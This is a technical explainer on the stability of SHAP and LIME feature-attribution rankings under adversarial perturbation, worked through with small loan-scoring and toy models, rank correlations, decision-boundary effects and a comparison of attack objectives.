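# How stable SHAP and LIME feature rankings are when the input is adversarially perturbed

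## What SHAP and LIME compute and what a stability test compares

SHAP and LIME explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents how much the feature contributed to the prediction. People mostly use these numbers to rank the features by absolute value and look at the top few. A stability test checks whether that ranking holds when the input changes a little. The harshest tests use a change chosen to either flip the prediction or scramble the explanation.

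The top few features matter because people act on them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. That list is a good reason to stop trusting the classifier, despite its accuracy. But the list would be weak evidence if a nearly identical post would have produced a quite different one.

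### A loan model with four features

Most classifiers compute a continuous score first and a class second. Take a bank's model that scores loan applicants on income, debt, years in the current job (tenure) and the share of their credit limit in use (utilisation). Measure each feature in standard deviations from the average applicant, so that 0 is average and 1 is fairly high, and suppose the score is

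f(x) = 0.1 + 1.0 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.5 × tenure − 0.6 × utilisation

The score f(x) is the log-odds of approval. When it is above zero, the probability of approval exceeds one half and the model predicts "approve"; otherwise it predicts "refuse". The inputs where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

The clean input, x, is an applicant with income 0.9, debt 1.0, tenure 0.6 and utilisation 0.2. Its score is 0.38, a 59% probability of approval, so the model narrowly approves the loan. A real bank would probably use a more complicated model, but a linear formula lets the reader check every attribution by hand.

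### SHAP: credit relative to a background

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Start with none of the applicant's values, add them one at a time, and note how far the output moves at each step. The size of a move can depend on which values came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, the attribution is

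φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output given only the values in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four features, it equals 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other features, and 1/12 for each of the six sets of one or two features.

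A scoring model cannot run on two values out of four, so computing v(S) requires substitutes for the missing ones. SHAP takes them from background data, a set of reference rows that usually comes from the training set. For each row, the software keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, copies the rest from the row and runs the model. The average output over all the rows is v(S). According to the SHAP library's documentation, the background data for its general-purpose explainer can be anything from a single reference row to the whole training set. For tree models, the SHAP developers suggest 100 to 1,000 random rows.

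Copying values this way treats the features as if they were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the interventional choice and contrast it with a conditional one, which averages only over cases that match the applicant on the features in S. The two agree only if the features are independent. Debt and utilisation surely aren't, so the interventional version will score some imaginary applicants who have maxed out their cards but owe almost nothing. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average and then assume independence to make it computable. This is one reason "the SHAP values" of a prediction can refer to more than one set of numbers.

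Changing the background can change SHAP attributions even when the model and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature example, f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a single reference row of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature in the order is switched to its input value, so each feature gets 1/2 after averaging over the two orders. With a reference row of (1, 0), the attributions are 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

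Whatever the background, the attributions obey a sum rule:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average prediction over the background

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the background mean of feature i), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The applicant's attributions are 0.90 for income, −0.80 for debt, 0.30 for tenure and −0.12 for utilisation. They add up to 0.28, which is the score of 0.38 minus the average prediction of 0.10. The average prediction equals the model's constant term here because every feature mean is zero. Lundberg and Lee equate the two for all linear models with independent features, but this is correct only when the weighted feature means sum to zero.

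Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy the sum rule, give zero credit to an absent feature, and are consistent. Consistency means that a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. All three properties concern a single input, even consistency, which compares two models at that input. Sarpong and Commey list stability as a separate requirement, under which the distance between a model's explanations for two inputs should be at most some constant times the distance between the inputs.

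The exact formula needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, from the same 2017 paper, works with any model and avoids this limit by computing v(S) for only a sample of the sets. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose inputs mark each feature as present or absent. A set of k features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for sets of one or three and 1/8 for sets of two. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the software imposes the sum rule as a constraint instead. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when fitted to all the sets and an estimate when fitted to a sample. By default, the library uses 2n + 2,048 model evaluations, which is too few to cover every set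 once there are twelve or more features.

For tree models, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which passes down each tree and tracks what proportion of all the feature sets would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of exponentially with the number of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP's estimation variability as zero, and estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach low-variance values for one kidney-disease dataset. In a stability test, a difference between two TreeSHAP explanations therefore comes from the inputs, while part of the difference between two KernelSHAP explanations may come from random sampling.

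### LIME: a linear model fitted nearby

LIME starts from the observation that a complicated model may still look roughly linear close to one input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the procedure, which for a table of data runs as follows:

1. Generate artificial inputs around x, 5,000 of them by default, and run the model on each.
2. Weight each one by its proximity to x, using exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ is the kernel width.
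3. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted outputs, usually with a cap on how many features it may use.
4. Read the coefficients of this surrogate model as the attributions.

According to the LIME library's documentation, the tabular version centres its artificial inputs on the average of the training data unless the user turns on an option to centre them on x. The fit is local mostly because of the weighting, so the kernel width matters a lot. A very wide kernel produces one linear summary of the whole model, while a very narrow one leaves the regression with almost nothing to fit. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 1.5 for the loan model.

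The loan model is linear, so if LIME fits its surrogate to the raw feature values and the score, the surrogate recovers the model's weights of 1.0 for income, −0.8 for debt, −0.6 for utilisation and 0.5 for tenure. LIME's default regression penalises large coefficients, which shrinks these values slightly. Each weight is a local slope, the change in the score per unit change in that feature.

A SHAP value depends on where x lies relative to the background, whereas a LIME coefficient is a slope at x. SHAP ranks tenure above utilisation because this applicant's tenure is clearly above average and their utilisation is close to average. LIME reverses the order because the model is more sensitive to utilisation. Every other applicant to this bank gets the same LIME coefficients, but the SHAP values differ from person to person.

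Calling LIME's coefficient a "slope" simplifies what most users run, however. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that the standard implementation first cuts each continuous feature into bins, while another implementation, iml, skips that step. The default bins are quartiles. The surrogate then uses only whether an artificial input falls in the same quarter as x, and its coefficient measures the effect of being in that quarter rather than outside it. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that when the underlying model is linear, the average coefficient is still proportional to the slope. The factor depends on the bin, because it is the weighted average of the feature inside the applicant's bin minus the weighted average outside it.

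Their formula implies that a small change in the input can reorder LIME's ranking. Suppose the proximity weights are almost flat and income follows a bell curve. The factor is then about 1.69 in the top quarter and 0.43 in the quarter below, with the boundary at an income of 0.67. Consider an applicant in the top quarter for debt, whose debt coefficient is −1.36. At an income of 0.70, the income coefficient is 1.69 and income ranks first. At 0.65, the income coefficient is 0.43 and debt ranks first. This can happen far from the decision boundary, even though the model's slope is the same at both points. LIME's coefficients also vary from run to run because the artificial inputs are random.

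### A perturbation chosen to do damage

A perturbation is a small change δ to the input x, giving a perturbed input x′ = x + δ. Its size is capped by a limit ε, which is often the most that any one feature may change. The perturbation is adversarial if someone chooses δ within that limit to achieve an effect, such as a changed prediction, rather than drawing it at random.

The simplest way to pick it is the one-step sign method, also called the fast gradient sign method. Near x, the score changes by roughly the sum of each slope times the change in its feature. To push the score down as far as possible when every feature has the same allowance, move each one by the full ε against its slope:

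x′ᵢ = xᵢ − ε × sign(slope of f in feature i)

The sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. The score falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, or by exactly that much if the model is linear. In the loan example, the absolute slopes add up to 2.9. With ε = 0.2, income and tenure each drop by 0.2, and debt and utilisation each rise by 0.2. The score falls by 0.58, from 0.38 to −0.20. The probability of approval falls from 59% to 45%, which changes the decision from approval to refusal. An ε of just over 0.13 would have been enough to change the decision.

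Random changes of the same size would rarely do this. There are sixteen ways to move four features up or down by 0.2 each, and only one of them takes this applicant's score below zero. (The method as given needs a slope. A tree ensemble is flat almost everywhere, with jumps at its split points, so an attack on one has to find its direction by other means.)

### Turning two explanations into one number

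The ranking orders the features by absolute attribution, so that −0.80 outranks 0.30. Spearman correlation is the usual way to compare two rankings of the same n features. Take the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each feature, square it, add up the squares, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / [n × (n² − 1)]

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. This short form of the formula assumes no ties. For the SHAP values of the loan applicant before and after the sign step:

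| Feature | Value in x | SHAP at x | Rank | Value in x′ | SHAP at x′ | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | 1.0 | −0.80 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Tenure | 0.6 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilisation | 0.2 | −0.12 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 3 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. LIME without bins returns the same four slopes at both points, so its ρ is 1.

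Both sets of SHAP values are exact. SHAP correctly ranks the perturbed applicant's debt above income because the debt's difference from the average has a larger effect on the score. The order changed even though no attribution moved by more than 0.2, because income and debt started only 0.10 apart. A ranking can change abruptly even when the attributions change smoothly. The change in order therefore doesn't show that SHAP failed or that LIME explains the loan model better.

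### The test, and the choices that fix its meaning

A stability test explains an input x and a perturbed version x̃, then compares the two explanations, e(x) and e(x̃). *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) defines an explainer as locally robust if e(x̃) stays close to e(x) whenever the distance between x and x̃ is below ε. The paper's robustness score averages over many non-adversarial perturbations in a neighbourhood of x. An adversarial test instead searches that neighbourhood for a point where the explanation changes sharply, so an explainer can do well on the average and badly on the attack.

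A stability test keeps both the model and the explainer fixed. It therefore excludes attacks that alter the model, for example by retraining it with a modified loss so that its explanations mislead. The explainer must stay fixed because SHAP and LIME can differ on the same input, and comparing SHAP at x with LIME at x′ would mix that difference into the result. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even for the loan applicant, the correlation between SHAP and unbinned LIME is only ρ = 0.8 on the clean input.

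With the model and the explainer fixed, a reported correlation still has no definite meaning until four choices are on the table.

- The attack, with its goal and its ε. A label-flipping attack tries to change the predicted class. A label-preserving attack tries to change the explanation while the class stays put, and Vascotto and colleagues use "adversarial attack" on an explanation only in this second sense. Size matters as much as the goal. With ε = 0.1 in the loan example, the sign step leaves the score at 0.09 and the loan approved, yet income and debt have already swapped places and ρ is 0.8.
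- The explained output, meaning the number that the attributions refer to. For an XGBoost classifier (a widely used tree ensemble), SHAP explains the log-odds by default; for a scikit-learn random forest it explains probabilities. LIME takes probabilities from the model, and explains either a class that the user has fixed or whichever class comes out on top. Under the second setting, the two explanations may refer to different classes once an attack has flipped the label.
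- The explainer's settings. If the bank's background data contained only applicants with an average income of 0.5, the clean applicant's income attribution would be 0.40 instead of 0.90, and debt would lead the ranking before any attack. Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP by default selects ten top features. On a 30-feature input the other twenty then sit tied at zero, which the short Spearman formula cannot handle. For LIME the settings include the bins, the kernel width and the number of samples.
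- The measure. Spearman counts a swap between third and fourth place exactly as heavily as a swap between first and second, which is odd if people read only the top of the list. Other rank measures weight the top more, or ignore everything below it.

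## Why crossing a decision boundary changes the order of the features

A decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals a chosen threshold. In the loan model, that threshold is zero. The bank could raise it to 0.5 without changing the model's weights, and every attribution for the score would stay the same. With the threshold at zero, an applicant whose score falls from 0.01 to −0.01 loses the loan, while one whose score falls from 0.31 to 0.29 keeps it, although both scores fall by the same amount.

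SHAP also uses inputs from both sides of the boundary, whichever side x is on. To compute v(S), it evaluates the model on inputs that take some features from x and the rest from background data, and many of these inputs fall in the other class. Crossing the boundary therefore doesn't change how SHAP values are calculated, as long as the explained output is the score of a fixed class.

Explanations can also differ when the label is the same. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed clearly at a point where the predictions matched. One reason they give is that explainers run the model on inputs unlike any in the data, where two equally accurate models can behave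 differently.

Still, an attack that flips the label can reorder the features, and it can do so in three ways:

- The explained output switches, because the software explains whichever class the model now predicts.
- The model uses different features on the other side.
- The feature values themselves have moved, which changes SHAP values even in a linear model.

### Example A: a linear model, where only the values move

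Take a linear score with four features:

f = 2a − 1.5b + c + 0.5d

The model predicts the positive class when f is above zero. The background is a single row of zeros, so each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its value. The attack is the one-step sign method with ε = 0.15, which lowers a, c and d and raises b.

| Feature | Value in x | SHAP at x | Value in x′ | SHAP at x′ | LIME slope at both |
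|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 2.0 |
| b | 0.20 | −0.300 | 0.35 | −0.525 | −1.5 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.100 | −0.05 | −0.050 | 1.0 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.600 | | −0.150 | |

The label flips, and features a and b swap first and second place when ranked by absolute attribution, while d stays third and c stays fourth. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

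The top two features swap before the label flips, so the flip did not cause the swap. After a sign step of size ε, the absolute attribution of a is 0.6 − 2ε and that of b is 0.3 + 1.5ε. These are equal at ε ≈ 0.086, while the score reaches zero only at ε = 0.12. An attacker who stopped at ε = 0.10 would have swapped the two features without changing the label.

The attack also determines the direction of the swap. In a linear model, the sign step lowers each feature's signed attribution by ε times the absolute value of its weight. Attributions that support the original class therefore shrink towards zero, while those that oppose it grow in absolute size. A large enough step turns a supporting feature into an opposing one, as happens to c here. A label-flipping attack on a linear model tends to move opposing features up a ranking by absolute SHAP value, even though the model's weights stay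 the same.

As with the loan applicant, LIME without bins has a ρ of 1. This also holds if LIME explains the probability instead of the log-odds, assuming it samples evenly in all directions around the input. For instance, with a very narrow kernel, each slope becomes the weight times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor rises from 0.229 to 0.249, so all four slopes grow by about 9% and keep their order. With bins, the slopes can change, as they did for the loan applicant whose income crossed a quartile.

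### The same pair when the explained class switches

People sometimes rank signed attributions to see which features contributed most for a class and which contributed most against it. With this ranking, the Spearman correlation in example A can take its best or worst possible value, depending on a software setting.

| What the ranking uses | Order at x | Order at x′ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute SHAP values | a, b, d, c | b, a, d, c | 0.8 |
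| Signed SHAP values, positive class both times | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b | 1 |
| Signed SHAP values, predicted class each time | a, d, c, b | b, c, d, a | −1 |

In a two-class model, the log-odds of one class are the negative of the log-odds of the other, so switching the explained class multiplies every attribution by −1. This reverses the features' signed order but not their order by absolute value. LIME's slopes for the negative class are likewise −2, 1.5, −1 and −0.5, so a LIME run that explains whichever class is predicted also gets a signed ρ of −1, even though the linear model's weights have not changed. A signed correlation for a flipped pair therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which class the attributions explain.

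With three or more classes, the switch can reorder absolute attributions too, because each class has its own weights. Suppose the first class scores 2a + b, the second a + 2b, and the third always 0, again with a background of zeros. At a = 1.05 and b = 1, the first class has the highest score, 3.10 to the second's 3.05, and its SHAP values are 2.10 for a and 1.00 for b. If a drops to 0.95, the second class has the highest score, 2.95 to the first's 2.90, and its SHAP values are 0.95 for a and 2.00 for b. The top feature has changed from a to b, even though each class's ranking is the same at both points.

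### Example B: the model uses different features on the other side

A linear model's feature weights are the same for every input. For a model to use different features on different inputs, one feature has to change another's effect on the output. A minimal example has three features, a, b and c. The model returns b if a is above 0 and c otherwise, and it predicts the positive class when the output exceeds 0.5. The background is the single row (a, b, c) = (−1, 0, 0).

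When a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the output is 1. Changing a alone to −0.1 lowers the output to 0.2 and flips the label.

The SHAP values at the first point follow from which features depend on others to affect the output. In the background, a is negative, so the model initially returns c.

1. The value b = 1 reaches the output only when both a and b take their values from the input. They share the 1 equally, 0.5 each.
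2. On its own, c adds 0.2.
3. When a turns positive, the model stops using c, and that 0.2 is lost. The loss needs both a and c to take their input values, so they share it, −0.1 each.

The SHAP values are 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.1 for c, which add up to 1. At a = −0.1, the model returns c for every mixed input, and the SHAP values are 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.2 for c. The ranking changes from b, a, c to c first, with a and b tied. If tied features share their average rank, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.87.

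Here b fell from first place to an attribution of zero, although neither its value nor the explained output changed. This happened because the model used b for the original input but doesn't use it for the perturbed one. SHAP reports this change correctly, and an explainer that kept the original ranking would have been wrong.

The label flip is incidental in this example too. If c were 0.8, the output would go from 1 to 0.8 and the prediction would stay positive, but the SHAP values would still go from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0, 0, 0.8). When c was 0.2, the label happened to change at the same line where the model changes which features it uses.

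Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) use a similar model in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* to make a different criticism. Their model returns 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ = 2 and a standard normal background, the SHAP value of x₁ is 3.75 for any positive x₁, whether 0.01 or 3, and −3.75 for any negative x₁. The SHAP value of x₂ drops from 3.75 to −0.75 when x₁ goes from positive to negative. They found the same flat pattern for standard tabular LIME, and would prefer an attribution for x₁ that grew as the input approached the switch. For a stability test, this means that a reader can't tell from the SHAP values at x whether a tiny step would change them.

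### When attributions slide and when they jump

The SHAP values in Example B jump because the output they explain jumps. If the score is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the score, its SHAP values are continuous too. With a fixed, finite background, v(S) is an average of scores at mixed inputs, and each mixed input moves no farther than x does. This makes v(S) continuous, and a SHAP value is a weighted sum of these averages, so it is also continuous. How far the SHAP values can move for a given change in x depends on how steep the score is.

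To see this at work, replace the hard switch in example B with a dial g that rises evenly from 0 at a = −0.1 to 1 at a = 0.1, and let the model return g × b + (1 − g) × c. By the same sharing argument, the SHAP values are now 0.4g for a, 0.5g for b and 0.2 − 0.1g for c. The endpoints are as before, but the values slide from one set to the other. As a falls:

- at a = −0.020, c overtakes a;
- at a = −0.025, the output passes 0.5 and the label flips;
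- at a = −0.033, c overtakes b and takes first place.

The label flips between the two changes of order and coincides with neither.

Several commonly used outputs and explainers are not continuous. When a feature crosses a split point in a tree model and the output jumps, the SHAP values jump too, because half of the feature sets include that feature and the mixed inputs built from them also cross the split. In a large ensemble, one split may change the total very little, but several trees may split at nearly the same value, and their jumps can add up. Split points can lie anywhere, including deep inside one class.

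When the explained output is the hard label, it jumps at the decision boundary. In example A, suppose the output is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. Just before the score reaches zero, at ε = 0.12, the SHAP values of a, b, c and d are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and 0.67. Just after, they are 0.42, −0.58, −0.25 and 0.42. Of all the feature subsets, only the full set has changed class. The Shapley formula gives it a weight of 1/4 in every feature's attribution, so all four values drop by exactly 1/4. That moves b from third place to first in the absolute ranking. The SHAP values for the log-odds barely change over the same step, and b ranks first both before and after. Crossing the boundary directly changes the explanation here because of the choice of explained output, as it does when the software switches to explaining the newly predicted class.

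Raw gradients can jump even when the score is continuous. Suppose the score is the larger of two features, a and b. At (1.01, 1) the slopes are 1 for a and 0 for b, and at (0.99, 1) they are 0 and 1. With a background of zeros, the SHAP values for a and b go from 0.510 and 0.500 to 0.495 and 0.505. Both methods reverse the order of the features, but each slope changes by 1, while no SHAP value changes by more than 0.015. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have many points where the slope changes abruptly. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, cite a result by Dombrowski and colleagues that inputs with similar predictions can have widely different explanations in these networks, and that smoothing the model reduces the problem.

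### LIME's kernel mixes the two sides

A LIME slope is the model's gradient smoothed over a neighbourhood of the input, and the kernel width σ sets the amount of smoothing. Near a point where the model's behaviour changes, the neighbourhood covers both sides of the change.

For example B with its original hard switch, the effect has an exact formula if LIME skips the bins, draws unlimited samples around x with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, applies its usual proximity weights, and fits an ordinary regression without a penalty. The weighted samples are then normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ / √(σ² + 2). The slope for b is the share of the weight that falls where a is positive, and the slope for c is the remaining share. The slope for a is the size of the jump, 0.8, times the density of the weighted samples at a = 0.

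| Kernel width | Slopes of a, b, c at a = 0.1 | Slopes of a, b, c at a = −0.1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.16, 0.00, 1.00 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 1.77, 0.76, 0.24 | 1.77, 0.24, 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 1.30 | 0.47, 0.56, 0.44 | 0.47, 0.44, 0.56 | −1 |

The narrowest kernel covers almost only the side of the switch that x is on, and its slopes for b and c are correct. At a width of 0.20, the regression mostly fits the jump in the model's output at the switch. It gives feature a by far the largest slope, although changing a has no effect on the output unless it crosses the switch. The ranking looks steadier at this width because of a's slope, which reflects the jump rather than the model's behavior on either side.

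The last row uses the width that LIME's default rule gives for three features, 0.75 × √3. Both sides now get nearly equal weight, and b and c differ by only 0.12. No slope changes by more than 0.12 between the two points, but ρ is −1, the same as when b went from 1.00 to 0.00. The correlation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the small change from the large one.

Mixing can also give a feature the wrong sign. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a local linear model to their two-sided example, x₂ got a clearly positive slope for x₁ between −0.4 and 0, where x₂ lowers the output. The slope in x₂ is 8 on the right and −4 on the left, so the average is positive when more than a third of the weight comes from the right.

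In *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with a band of class 1 between two regions of class 0, where only one of the two features matters. They compared LIME at kernel widths of 1 and 2. The relevant feature's attribution differed strongly between the widths at two points near the edges of the band, but hardly differed at a point well inside class 0. The irrelevant feature never ranked above the relevant one, so a rank correlation between the widths would have been perfect at all three points. The example is evidence that the size of LIME attributions is fragile near a boundary, but it provides little information about their order.

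Another of their examples comes closer to a reordering. The model's output rises gently with y; along x it is flat, then climbs steeply, then falls away slowly. At a point near the top of the climb, a fit to samples with variance 0.5 gave slopes of −0.033 for x and 0.098 for y. With variance 2.0 they were 0.084 and 0.102. The sign of x flipped and it nearly caught up with y, without any change in the input. (Pooling the samples gave 0.029 for x, which matches neither.)

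Widening the kernel can make LIME's explanations more stable, because a broad average changes slowly from one input to the next. In tests on five datasets, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that explanations of neighbouring inputs mostly became more alike, or stayed about as alike, as the kernel widened. The error of the local fit grew over the same range before levelling off, so some of the stability at wide settings arises because LIME no longer describes the neighbourhood of x.

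LIME reports R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, but R² may not drop when the mixing makes the attributions unreliable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested LIME on a random forest of 200 trees, with one numerical feature cut into bins. The attributions changed while R² stayed essentially constant, so a steady R² doesn't prove that the attributions are stable. The experiment changed how a feature was represented and involved no attack, so it doesn't settle what R² does near a boundary.

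### Several pieces of boundary at similar distances

A real classifier's decision boundary can bend, so that an input has boundary on several sides. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found that this was a leading cause of disagreement between repeated LIME runs on the same input. They attribute this to each run sampling different nearby boundary points, which usually have different tangents and therefore different slopes. When one point is much nearer than the rest, it dominates every run.

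Under the resulting rule, an input counts as stable if its second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% farther away than its nearest. The paper tests the rule with both LIME and KernelSHAP on 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets, one of diabetes patients with 8 features and a synthetic one with 100. It reports 89.2% precision and 95.1% recall, but its own table of outcomes implies averages of about 92% and 91%. The exact figures should therefore be treated with some caution, though the rule clearly has some predictive value.

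On a flat boundary, there are always other points only slightly farther away than the nearest, so which one is second-nearest depends on how densely the search samples the boundary. These neighbours don't change the feature ranking, because they share a tangent. The search found an average of 3.67 boundary points within 5% of the nearest distance for a logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Across five models, this count had a correlation of 0.84 with the average disagreement between runs, which fits the explanation, though five models is a small sample.

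These results concern randomness at a fixed input. The same inputs seem likely to be easy targets for an attack too, since a small step can change which piece of the boundary is nearest and therefore which slopes dominate. Madaan and colleagues did not test this, and list the link between run-to-run uncertainty and fragility under perturbation as future work.

Hill and colleagues also emphasize the shape of the boundary. In their opening illustration, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and get the same diagnosis from the model. The top feature by gradient differs between them because the boundary nearby is jagged, but the explanations agree when the boundary is smoothed.

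GPEC quantifies this effect. It treats explanations at known inputs as evidence about the explanation at a new one, and gives that evidence less weight when the boundary between them is complicated. It measures complication by the distance along the boundary, which equals the straight-line distance when the boundary is flat and grows with every bend. The method averages over many boundary points, giving the most weight to those near each input. A theorem in the paper shows that bending a flat stretch of boundary lowers the similarity between any two inputs.

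In experiments with tree ensembles on tabular data, a stronger penalty on the number of leaves, which makes the model simpler, reduced GPEC's average uncertainty from 1.573 to 1.158 on a census dataset and from 2.665 to 0.250 on German credit data. For an image classifier on CIFAR10, it barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028. Since GPEC's definition includes boundary complexity, the falling scores mostly confirm that it measures what it was designed to measure. They don't show that SHAP rankings change more under attack near a jagged boundary. The method does give a reason not to use distance to the boundary alone as a warning sign, because an input close to a long flat boundary may have a steadier explanation than an input farther from a jagged boundary.

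### Label and ranking can change separately

Example A alone can produce all four combinations of changed or unchanged label and changed or unchanged ranking. The points below all lie along the same sign step.

| Pair compared | Scores | Absolute SHAP order | Label | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 and ε = 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35 | a, b, d, c in both | same | same |
| ε = 0 and ε = 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10 | a, b, d, c, then b, a, d, c | same | changed |
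| ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15 | 0.10, −0.15 | b, a, d, c in both | changed | same |
| ε = 0 and ε = 0.15 | 0.60, −0.15 | a, b, d, c, then b, a, d, c | changed | changed |

The two pairs with a changed ranking each have a ρ of 0.8, and in both, features a and b swapped order at ε ≈ 0.086. A researcher who kept only the inputs whose class flipped would attribute the last pair's reordering to the class change and miss the second pair.

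The ranking column also depends on which attribution value is used to rank the features. If they are ranked by signed attribution for the positive class, the order is a, d, c, b at all four points. If they are ranked by signed attribution for the predicted class, the order reverses completely in both pairs where the label flips, including the pair whose order by absolute attribution stayed the same.

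## Choosing the attack: change the label or keep it

Every attack has an objective, a quantity that the search makes as large as it can within the size limit ε. Since a label and a ranking can change separately, the choice of objective largely decides which kind of instability a test is able to find. Write L for the classification loss, which grows as the model's confidence in the original class falls, and D for some measure of the difference between two explanations. There are three main options:

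- Label-flipping: maximise L at x′.
- Label-preserving: maximise D(e(x), e(x′)) subject to class(x′) = class(x).
- Joint: maximise D(e(x), e(x′)) subject to class(x′) ≠ class(x).

A bank might want to know whether the stated reasons for a borderline decision change when a small change to the input reverses it. A label-flipping attack can test this, but the search for a flip doesn't take the explanation into account, so a different flip of the same size might have produced a much lower rank correlation.

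A label-preserving attack measures how far someone could change the explanation without changing the model's decision. This matters most to an auditor, because there is no change in the decision to alert them to the attack.

The joint attack searches for the largest explanation change among perturbations that flip the label. It can instead maximize a weighted sum, L + λD, but either term alone can make the sum large, so the label still needs to be checked. The explained output must also be the score of a fixed class. Otherwise, with signed attributions, flipping the label can be enough to produce a large D.

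Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare the first two objectives for text classifiers in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* and point out that the two have opposite label constraints. Their label-preserving attack scores each candidate by how much its explanation differs from the original, and sets the score to zero if the label has changed.

In the loan example, the SHAP ranking can change just as much when the label stays the same. At ε = 0.2, the sign step changed the decision from approval to refusal, and the SHAP rankings before and after had a ρ of 0.6. A different perturbation moves income from 0.9 to 0.85, debt from 1.0 to 1.08, tenure from 0.6 to 0.42 and utilisation from 0.2 to 0.37. The SHAP values become 0.850, −0.864, 0.210 and −0.222, so the same two pairs swap places and ρ is again 0.6, but the score is 0.074 and the loan is still approved.

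In this example, an attack within this limit can't change the label without also changing the ranking. The score stays above 0.1 as long as income outranks debt and tenure outranks utilisation, so any refusal involves a swap in at least one of those pairs. A researcher who tested only label flips would therefore see a changed ranking every time.

### Random noise of the same size

The correlation can be low after an attack because the input moved at all or because it moved in a carefully chosen direction. Comparing the attack with random perturbations of the same size separates these two effects. Of the sixteen ways to move the loan applicant's features by 0.2 each, nine keep the SHAP ranking, six swap one pair (ρ = 0.8) and one swaps both pairs (ρ = 0.6). If all sixteen are equally likely, the average correlation is 0.9. Random movement therefore accounts for an average of 0.1 of the attack's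 0.4 drop in correlation, and the choice of direction accounts for the other 0.3.

A search that tries many candidates and keeps the worst has an advantage over a single random draw, even when its guidance is useless. Besides the average, another sensible control is therefore to draw the same number of random candidates and keep the worst. In the loan example, sixteen random draws include the double swap 64% of the time, so an attack that needed sixteen tries to find it would give little evidence that its guidance helps.

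Noise should also meet any other constraints on the attack, such as keeping the label unchanged or limiting how many words are replaced. If only one of the two is constrained, the comparison also measures the effect of the constraint.

### How a label-preserving attack finds its direction

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced attacks of this kind for image classifiers. The features are pixels, and the explanation is a map of pixel importance, scaled to sum to 1. Without this scaling, a perturbation that only doubled every attribution would count as a large change.

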